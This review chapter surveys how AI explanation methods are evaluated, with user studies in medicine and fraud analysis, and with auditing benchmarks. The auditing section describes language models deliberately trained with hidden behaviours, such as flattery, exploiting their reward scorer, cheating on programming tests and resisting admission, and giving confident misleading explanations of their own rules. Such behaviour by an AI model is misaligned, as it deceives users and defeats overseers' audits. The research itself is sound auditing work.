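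Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They went back to the 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. The typical experiment had no practice trials, about 30 questions and no feedback. Berger and colleagues then estimated how teams compared with the better of their members:

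| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on answers | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on answers | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible because someone who never sees the outcome can't learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and the interval for the 24 effect sizes includes zero.

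This analysis can't settle whether combining feedback with explanations improves team performance. Its sample includes the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants had both, and the human-AI teams outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. These results therefore count as successes for the combination. But teams with feedback and a confidence figure did just as well without explanations, and the good results may have come from choosing an AI about as accurate as the people. An experiment that randomly assigned both feedback and explanations would separate these causes.

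If Berger and colleagues are right, some workplaces will benefit from explanations much more than others. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether she was right to trust the AI, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### What the task demands

Averages across all tasks can also hide a benefit that occurs only in some of them. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps and sorts them by the participants' task. Forty-seven of the studies compared the maps with no explanation. In at least one condition, 55 per cent of these found that the maps improved performance, 30 per cent found that they impaired it and 70 per cent found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report all three results.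 They also give equal weight to strong and weak results, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance.

Sorting the studies by the type of question people answered made the pattern clearer. Some questions were about the AI, such as what it would predict or whether it had a fault, and others were about the picture, such as which species of bird it showed. Maps helped more often with questions about the AI, and the most consistent evidence came from tasks in which people had to find a bug or bias. For questions about the picture, no convincing evidence showed that maps improved classification, whether the pictures were easy or difficult. Two studies found a benefit, but they compared performance only with random guessing or random highlighting.

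When the maps helped also depended on the type of question. For questions about the AI, the benefit usually appeared when the AI was wrong, because the map could draw attention to something odd, such as the snow behind a husky. For questions about the picture, the maps helped only when the AI was right, because they could point to the part worth examining. When the AI was wrong, they could instead point people to the wrong place or make a mistaken label seem justified.

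Müller found that a task's wording was a poor guide to what it required of people. Colin and colleagues always asked people to predict a classifier's output. Attribution maps helped when this meant spotting a bias or learning to distinguish similar leaves, but not when it meant working out why the classifier kept making mistakes. A benchmark that grouped these tasks together as "forward simulation" would average their results and hide the most important difference between them.

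A map can help even with questions about the picture when it provides exactly the information a person lacks. One kind of map helped experienced chess players choose a move, which depends partly on looking at the right squares, though two other kinds made their choices worse. People who saw maps while learning to distinguish similar categories also did better in a later test. In most decisions, however, people already know where to look. Someone estimating a stranger's age can see the wrinkles, and highlighting them doesn't show what age they indicate.

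Explanations can affect people's speed as well as their accuracy. Müller cites several studies in which saliency maps slowed down or overloaded people, including experts developing an AI. Only about 15 per cent of the studies measured how long people took, so many of those that found no effect on accuracy may have missed a slowdown.

### Professionals

At least 62 per cent of the studies in Müller's review used lay participants with no training in the task, and only 9 per cent used experts in the relevant field. The few studies with experts were discouraging. Saliency maps usually did not help medical professionals interpret images, and they did not make experts more accurate at classifying sonar images of mines. In one medical study, explanations helped when the AI was right but could also lead experts to see disease in normal images.

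In one of two closely related experiments with fraud analysts, Jesus and colleagues (2021, *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*) showed the analysts real transactions and added information in stages: first the transaction data alone, then a score from a working fraud model, and finally an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a similar method called TreeInterpreter. The analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover part of that loss, but the analysts were still less accurate than with the data alone.

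In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a design closer to how analysts would use the explanations. They found no evidence that any of the three methods added to what analysts could do without explanations. A null result does not prove that explanations are useless. Both experiments used professionals and a realistic subject, so recruiting the right people was not enough to make the earlier conclusion hold.

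Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on a larger group of professionals in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In this randomised study, 457 American hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw only an AI's predictions, while others also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays. The AI was sometimes a normal model and sometimes one with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without an AI, the clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate. The AI changed this by the following number of percentage points:

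| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps should have been most useful with the biased models, because they could show a clinician that the AI was relying on something medically irrelevant. But the heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, and the interval for that improvement ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Clinicians had the patient's history and the X-ray, so they could reject the AI's diagnosis without understanding the AI, but the biased models still misled them.

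The clinicians' results, like those of the lay experiments, suggest that people should not count on an explanation to protect them from wrong advice. Online workers judging beer reviews and clinicians reading X-rays have little in common, yet explanations that could in principle have exposed errors did not reliably protect either group. Lay studies are therefore useful for identifying risks. If an explanation makes ordinary readers accept more wrong answers, a hospital has good reason to check for the same problem before installing it.

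The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participants, but a large one between people who were better than the AI and people who were worse. Skill relative to the AI may therefore matter more than a professional title. A lay experiment in which people are about as good as the AI, as in Bansal and colleagues' work, may be a better model of a doctor using a diagnostic AI than one in which people are nearly guessing, as they were with fake hotel reviews.

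Professionals also have knowledge that can help them use an explanation. A radiologist who sees a heatmap over a patch of lung knows what to look for next, while a lay reader learns very little from it, so an explanation that fails in a lay experiment could still help a specialist. An explanation that helps lay people could also be useless to a specialist who already knows everything it points out. Both clinicians and lay volunteers behave differently when a mistake has consequences. Jabbour's clinicians worked through written cases in an online survey, with no patient waiting and no colleague to ask, so their results are better evidence of how heatmaps affect a clinician's judgement than of how many misdiagnoses the heatmaps would prevent on a ward.

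## Tests on models whose hidden behaviour is known

Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately biased models, but the clinicians' job was still to diagnose the patient. A developer or auditor has to find out what is wrong with the model itself, often without knowing what to look for. The *auditing game* tests how well people can do this. Researchers train a model to do something it would not otherwise do, such as flatter every user, and investigators try to find the behaviour without being told what it is. Some investigators get an extra tool, such as an explanation method that reads the model's activations, and the rest do not. The tool's score, called its *uplift*, is calculated like the simulatability gain, as the share of searches that succeed with the tool minus the share that succeed without it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check the investigators'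 findings against a known answer, which explanations of ordinary models lack.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of the four teams of human investigators discovered the model's hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. But four searches are too few to measure how much a tool helps investigators, and a team can't repeat the test once it has learned the answer.

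### An automated investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using a language model as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as scepticism about AI regulation when the user mentions a specific law, appear only in particular circumstances. There are 56 models, four for each behaviour. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them also had weaker or stronger training that made them less likely to admit to the behaviour.

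The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and may also have one tool. At the end of each search it lists ten guesses, and it succeeds if a separate language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. It searched every model 16 times with each tool, so each success rate below is based on 896 searches:

| Available besides chat | Reads the model's internals | Successful searches | Uplift in points |
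|---|---|---|---|
| Automated text completion | No | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Automated sampling of user messages | No | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Automated prefilling | No | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% | |
| The same three techniques without automation | No | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | No | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% | −13.2 |

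The three best tools only query the model. They have it continue plain text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer that the investigator has begun. In the automated versions, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The techniques were no better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to write the prompts itself, so most of the improvement seems to come from running many different prompts. AuditBench limits how much the investigator writes but not how much its tools return, so a tool that runs more prompts has an advantage.

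Tools that read a model's internals helped with only some models. When a model had learned its behaviour from documents and had weaker training against admitting it, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points compared with chat alone. Steering towards honesty, which changes the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers, made results worse overall.

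Some tools clearly helped on individual models, which the averages don't show. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 searches with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which had picked up features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with automated text completion or prefilling. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model and 11 others to develop the tools, so these results may overstate how well the tools work.

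The scoring is generous, because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. A real auditor would have to follow up every guess, and a tool that produced one correct lead and nine false ones might waste more time than it saved. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

### When good evidence doesn't help

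Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced informative output by themselves but did not make the investigator more successful, which they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. One cause was that the investigator sometimes did not use a tool at all, as happened in two thirds of the searches that offered text completion without automation.

Other tools distracted the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. Half of these searches tested ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which was not one of the planted behaviours. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those as well.

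The investigator could miss a hidden behaviour even when it had relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

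How much a tool helps therefore depends on who uses it. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of the same evidence. Experienced human auditors might too, but AuditBench did not test any. The gap is also a reason for developers not to judge a tool by its output alone, since a clue that looks obvious to someone who already knows the hidden behaviour may mean little to an investigator still looking for it.

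### A known rule and ten examples

An investigator with a new tool may succeed because the tool revealed something inside the model or because it prompted better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by fixing how many of the model's answers the investigator could see. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each input lists ten facts, and each model follows a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of them. For example, a car-buying model might accept any red car and any other car with more than 200 horsepower.

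Zhong and colleagues also trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully and another third to give a confident explanation that cited only irrelevant facts. The remaining third had no training in explaining.

A language model then saw ten inputs with the planted-rule model's decisions on them, sometimes with a tool's output for the same inputs, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. A second language model applied this rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of its answers that match the planted-rule model's decisions, so Pando is a forward simulation test.

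Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of a reader who makes the best possible use of the information, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

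where $I$ is the information that the tool's output carries about the decision beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input already provide. If a truthful explanation gives away the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. The left-hand side means that extra information never hurts an ideal reader. It can easily hurt a real one, as the searches with Petri showed.

The average accuracies, with margins of error of about two points either way, were:

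| Added to the ten examples | Models with no explanation | Models that explain truthfully | Models that mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | **81.8%** | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | **79.7%** | 79.4% | **78.7%** |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
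| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The only internal tools that reliably helped were gradients, which measure how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in each part of the input, and relevance patching, which refines the same idea. When the models' own explanations were truthful, asking for them worked best. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, relevance patching was the best source of extra information, with gains of about four to five points.

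Relevance patching had a larger advantage when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, it added about ten points for the models that gave no explanation or a misleading one. It was better at showing which facts mattered than at revealing the exact rule. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the facts named in the guessed rule matched those in the real one, and relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent for models with no explanation. But a tree that uses four facts can contain 15 separate tests, each with its own threshold. On those trees, no language-model reader got more than 61 per cent of the decisions right, whatever tool it had.

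Some of the gain may also come from the reader's poor use of the examples. A simple program that had no tool but knew the rule had to be a decision tree scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three conditions. For the misleading models, its score was almost the same as the language model's with relevance patching. An auditor rarely knows what form a model's rule takes, so she couldn't use this program in practice, but the case for internal tools looks weaker when they are compared with it than with the unaided language model.

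To see why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the importance scores that several methods gave to facts about cars. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 55.5 per cent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, beyond what the fact's identity and value explained. The figure was 2.3 per cent for the logit lens, which translates the model's intermediate computations into words. Its scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, so they could show that the model had detected the car's colour without showing whether colour affected the decision.

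### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour that models had picked up by themselves. They ran each model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A stronger language model flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30 per cent of the runs. To investigate the cause, it edited the prompt, ran the original model 30 more times after each edit and compared how often the behaviour occurred.

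For example, when Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it wrote in 26 of 30 runs that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had probably caused the mistake.

The same method can expose a misleading rationale. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

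Many of the investigator's explanations were probably incomplete, so Karvonen and colleagues based their answer key on the investigator's edits to prompts. They turned each edit into a claim that the change would alter the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled the claim true if the edit had changed the frequency by 50 points or more, and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. They left out edits with effects in between, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to have put many claims in the wrong group. The false claims were still plausible, since the investigator had thought them worth testing.

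A language model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without a tool that read Gemma's activations. The score is the chance that it gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On 1,294 claims, three different predictors achieved:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
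|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions substantially worse. The result was the same on a second model, and on a larger set of 4,433 claims that included behaviours with vaguer causes. Karvonen and colleagues also had another language model try overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

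The tools' output usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for three of the 479 claims in which the edit mattered. They also made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy on false claims rose from 74 to 81 per cent while its accuracy on true claims fell from 73 to 63 per cent.

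Predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing either the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The study therefore didn't test methods that work by intervening in the model. It's also unclear how high a score is possible, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without testing them.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, using the investigators' reports as examples. They then tested whether the explanations helped five simulator models predict the effects of edits. Before training, the explanations did not help. After training, they helped the weakest simulators but misled the strongest, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that models' explanations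 clearly helped, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the tasks. It is probably easier to explain a judgement based on a short table of patient data than to explain an odd mistake in a long conversation.

Training the models to answer yes or no to the claims themselves worked much better. Both models then predicted the effects of edits on their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 did. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well. The models had apparently learned how Qwen tends to behave, and there was no sign that Qwen had special access to its own reasons.

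### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one because the training that planted it leaves traces. Automated text completion succeeded in 82.6 to 86.6 per cent of searches on AuditBench models trained on documents, which implies about 31 per cent on those trained on conversations. A model recently trained on thousands of documents about its own flattery may produce similar text when asked to continue a page. If a model became flattering during ordinary training, an auditor would have no such documents to recover.

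Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Any large difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should therefore come mainly from the method of planting it.

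Results differed greatly depending on how the quirk had been trained into the model. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models that had learned it directly, but 16.3 per cent of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. When the researchers worked the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training instead of adding it afterwards, the figure was 10.8 per cent. No simple correction would remove these differences, because the ranking of training methods by difficulty changed between quirks, tools and base models. Mixing in unrelated training data made quirks easier to find about as often as it made them harder to find, although researchers had expected it to make them harder to find.

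The best results also generally depended on comparing the model's activations with those of a reference model, such as the same model before the quirk was added. Developers can do this when they make a small change to a model they already have, but a new frontier model may have no suitable counterpart. Szablewski and colleagues used harmless quirks and models with only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. The results are still good evidence against trusting a tool just because it succeeded on one set of planted behaviours.

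The results from natural behaviours do not confirm that planted ones are easier. Karvonen and colleagues contrast their findings with the clear uplift that such tools gave in auditing games, but the AuditBench results make that contrast less sharp. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit there on any type of model, and activation oracles beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The tasks also differ, because an investigator in an auditing game has to discover an unknown behaviour, while a predictor in the later study already knows the behaviour and has to judge what caused it. A tool could be good at the first task and useless for the second, whether or not anyone planted the behaviour. To tell whether the planting or the task explains the difference in results, researchers would have to give investigators the same task on both planted and natural behaviours.

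Natural behaviours have no known answer, so Karvonen and colleagues can check whether an edit matters but can't be sure that their investigator found every cause. In Pando, Zhong and colleagues know every fact the rule uses, so they can count both the facts a tool misses and the ones it wrongly reports. They also argue that a tool that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to solve harder problems. This is reasonable for tools that should work on any model, but less so for the sparse autoencoders. Other researchers had trained those on the original Gemma model, so they may have had no feature for a rule that Zhong and colleagues added later.

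Developers are already using internal tools on real incidents, where there is no planted answer. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team reported a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying tools that monitor a model's activations has become more urgent, and cites a report by OpenAI that its GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

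According to Lindsey, investigations of misbehaviour often depend on which parts of the context drove a model's decision or on what it was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators can answer many questions about context by editing the prompt and running the model again, and the tools in Karvonen and colleagues' study added nothing for these questions. It is much harder to check whether a model silently suspected it was being tested, and investigators most need tools that read activations for that.

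## What a shared behavioural benchmark would have to measure

An auditing game, a loan decision and a prediction test each produce a number for one explanation method on one task. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed collecting such numbers in one large table, with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method's help. For example, a cell might show how much a decision tree with a depth of less than four helps American doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30.

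### Predicting which method suits which task

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that the table would have a simple structure. Recommendation software predicts whether someone will like a film from a few qualities of the film and the viewer's taste for each of them. In the same way, a few factors might predict which method suits which task. If $a_{tk}$ is how much task $t$ calls for quality $k$, and $b_{mk}$ is how much of that quality method $m$ has, then performance would be roughly

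$$P_{tm} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{tk}\, b_{mk}$$

A table of 50 tasks and 20 methods has 1,000 cells, but if three factors explain the results, 210 numbers describe it (three for each task and three for each method). Researchers could then try a few methods on a new task and calculate how the others would do.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's candidate factors for tasks include the reader's time and expertise. For methods, they suggest the units an explanation is made of (raw inputs, concepts or whole examples), the number of units and whether the explanation groups them. They also warn that the table would be expensive to fill in, because every cell needs a test in a real application.

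Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, instead propose asking users what kind of explanation they want and then designing a method to produce it. For example, a chemist who uses a neural network to classify molecules might want to know which part of a molecule determined the classification. This approach works for people who know what kind of explanation they need, but it gives no way to choose between two methods that both provide it.

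### What researchers have built so far

Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) built *OpenHEXAI*, free software for running decision experiments. It includes seven datasets about lending, crime and education, two trained models for each dataset, six attribution methods, a website for participants and code that calculates the results. In a first benchmark, 371 lay people each made 20 decisions about either credit risk or whether a released prisoner would reoffend. Two of the four methods tested, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, calculate attributions from the model's gradients.

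| What participants saw | Credit risk: correct | Reoffending: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Case details only | 49.7% | 53.3% |
| Details and the AI's prediction | 62.4% | 54.5% |
| The same, with SmoothGrad | 55.2% | 52.8% |
| The same, with LIME | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| The same, with Integrated Gradients | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| The same, with SHAP | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| (The AI alone) | 67.5% | 59.5% |

On the credit task, people with SHAP or Integrated Gradients did better than the AI. On the reoffending task, the conditions differed by only about five points, and nobody beat the AI. A team that tested only one of the datasets would have reached quite different conclusions about SHAP depending on which one it chose.

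Ratings would have been a bad way to choose an explanation method. On the credit task, people found LIME the clearest (3.90 out of 5) and Integrated Gradients the least clear (3.20), but they were 13.5 points more accurate with Integrated Gradients than with LIME. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ratings generally support the objective results.

They also calculated that reliably detecting differences like these would take 154 participants for credit risk and 22,395 for reoffending. The reoffending number is probably larger mainly because the methods differed less on that task. They describe the reoffending data as noisier, but the standard errors were about the same for both tasks. The budget was $2,000, or about $5.40 per participant. At that rate, the larger study would cost about $121,000.

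*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* offers a cheap way to decide which explanation methods are worth testing on people. The researchers trained a machine learning model on the information participants would see and the correct answers, then tested it on new cases. If the model can't learn the task from an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. Unlike a simulator model, the trained model can't use general knowledge to guess the answer.

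The researchers compared its results with those of online workers, 20 per condition, on two yes-or-no tasks. In the first, workers judged whether increasing a certain input would raise a model's output. In the second, they judged whether the model's training data had a fault, in which the average age replaced the real ages of some high earners. One of the explanations came from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input.

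| Explanation | Effect of an increase: trained model | Effect of an increase: people | Data fault: trained model | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The trained model identified the helpful explanations on both tasks, although it was far more accurate than people. LIME was the best method for one task and the worst for the other. SHAP may have misled people about the effect of increasing an input, since they did worse than chance with it. A positive SHAP value doesn't imply that increasing the input will raise the output.

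Researchers have also tried to agree on experimental designs that others can reuse. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on Dagstuhl Seminar 25142, a meeting of specialists in AI and human-computer interaction in spring 2025. In one design, nurses choose which patient gets the only free intensive-care bed, first alone and then with an AI's ranking. Some nurses see just the ranking, while others also see one of two kinds of explanation. The AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and the researchers report results separately for its right and wrong rankings.

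In another design, medical experts correct a tumour classifier's labels, and the researchers retrain the classifier to see whether the corrections improved it. This directly tests explanations meant for debugging. The third design, about fairness in hiring, relies mostly on questionnaires. None of the designs includes a placebo explanation.

### Measuring an explanation by the decision it improves

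Percentages from different tasks are hard to compare, because some tasks leave much more room for improvement than others. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) first measure this room for improvement. They describe a task by the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the utility of each action in each state, and the signals the person sees before acting. For a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy, the state is whether the patient has the disease, and the signals are the patient's details, an AI's prediction and an explanation of that prediction.

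Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal goes with each state and always picks the best action. Her average score with signals $V$ is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid v\big]\Big]$$

where $u(a,s)$ is the utility of action $a$ in state $s$. Without any signals she does the same thing every time and scores $R_\varnothing$. With the full details of each case, $X$, she scores $R_X$. If she sees only the decisions that people made without explanations, $A^H$, she scores $R_{A^H}$. The average scores that people actually achieve with and without explanations are $B_{\text{with}}$ and $B_{\text{without}}$. This gives three measures:

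| Value of explanation | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | $R_X - R_\varnothing$ | How much anyone could gain from the details of each case |
| Human-complementary | $R_X - R_{A^H}$ | How much of that people's own decisions leave unused |
| Behavioural | $B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$ | How much people gain when they get the explanation |

None of the formulas compares the ideal reasoner with and without the explanation, because Guo and colleagues prove that the difference is zero. An explanation method calculates its output $z$ from the inputs $x$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$. Someone who already has both, and knows what they imply, therefore learns nothing about the state from seeing $z$ as well:

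$$p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat{y})$$

An explanation doesn't change the beliefs of someone who can already extract everything useful from the case, so her best action and her score stay the same. Anyone who gives people explanations therefore assumes that those people can't extract all of this unaided. This is a safe assumption about a busy doctor, whom an explanation can spare some of the analysis.

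The proof doesn't cover every use of explanations. In an audit, the unknown state may be a fact about the model, such as what data it was trained on. Two models can produce the same text with different activations, so a tool that reads activations could give even an ideal auditor new information.

### A biopsy example

Suppose 30 per cent of patients have a disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, while skipping the biopsy always scores 0.5. With no information about individual patients, the best policy is never to do a biopsy, which scores 0.50. Now suppose that 40 per cent of patients show a sign on their scans. Of those with the sign, 75 per cent have the disease, and nobody without it does. The best policy is to do a biopsy on everyone with the sign, which scores

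$$0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

The theoretic value is therefore 0.10. Doctors who don't always notice the sign will score less. Here is one way in which 100 patients could produce scores of 0.52 without explanations and 0.55 with them:

| | Biopsies among 40 patients with the sign | Biopsies among 60 patients without it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biopsies | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
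| Doctors without explanations | 20 | 6 | 0.52 |
| Doctors with explanations | 32 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Ideal reasoner | 40 | 0 | 0.60 |

The explanations gain 0.03 of a possible 0.10. In this example, an ideal reasoner who saw only the doctors' unaided decisions could not improve on them, so the human-complementary value is 0.08. The explanations capture three eighths of that value. Of the remaining 0.05, missed biopsies account for 0.02 and needless ones for 0.03. Needless biopsies are a good target for improvement, since the explanations have not reduced them at all.

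These values depend on the utilities. If skipping the biopsy scored 0.8, a 75 per cent chance of disease would not justify doing one, and the theoretic value would be zero. When people disagree on the utilities, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value over a range of them and reporting the lowest result.

### Reanalysing earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Heatmaps that highlighted important words raised accuracy by 10 points (95 per cent interval 7 to 13), and similar examples raised it by 8 (4 to 11). But heatmaps that highlighted *random* words also raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Guo and colleagues count all three as reliable improvements. If the random heatmaps are treated as a placebo, the real ones added only about three points, and the intervals overlap.

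Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the beer and book reviews from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The effects of explanations ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. People's own judgements had already captured nearly all the information in the explanations, and Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted the failure. This is plausible, but they already knew the result. A better test would be to predict the results for several new tasks before anyone runs the experiments.

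In their third example, an audit, they trained one model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. They then gave a reader, the language model Qwen3-14B, a prompt, one model's continuation and some sparse autoencoder features, and asked it whether that model had learned from toxic text. Three features contained almost all the useful information, but the reader's accuracy rose by only two points with three features and four points with five. The framework can therefore distinguish a tool that lacks information from a reader that fails to use it, whereas in AuditBench this could only be inferred from transcripts.

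### A specification

The experiments with people, simulator models and hidden behaviours suggest what a shared benchmark should contain:

| Requirement | What the experimenter does | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose and reader | Names the decision, who makes it and what errors cost | Applying a result to a different use |
| No-explanation control | Gives one group the same cases and AI outputs without explanations | Crediting the explanation with what people could do anyway |
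| Placebo control | Gives another group explanations of other cases, or random ones | Crediting the content with the effect of having something to read |
| Extra model errors | Includes more wrong outputs than the model normally produces | Missing harm that occurs only when the model is wrong |
| Leakage check | Tests a bare hint, such as the name of the class | Rewarding a method for giving away the answer |
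| Separate reliance figures | Reports correct switching and correct resistance | Mistaking obedience for good judgement |
| Time | Records how long each decision takes | Overlooking a slowdown |
| Retention | Takes the explanations away and tests people again | Mistaking dependence for learning |

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist for the first requirement. Researchers should name the problem, the audience and the action their findings make possible, then carry out the action and show that it works. The paper also says they should beat simple alternatives, such as rewording the prompt.

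Stating what an explanation is for makes it easier to find a test task with a known answer. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested explanations of AI agents that learn by trial and error. People had to work out which of four goals an agent was pursuing. They answered correctly 53.0 per cent of the time with the best explanation method and 34.9 per cent with the second best, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

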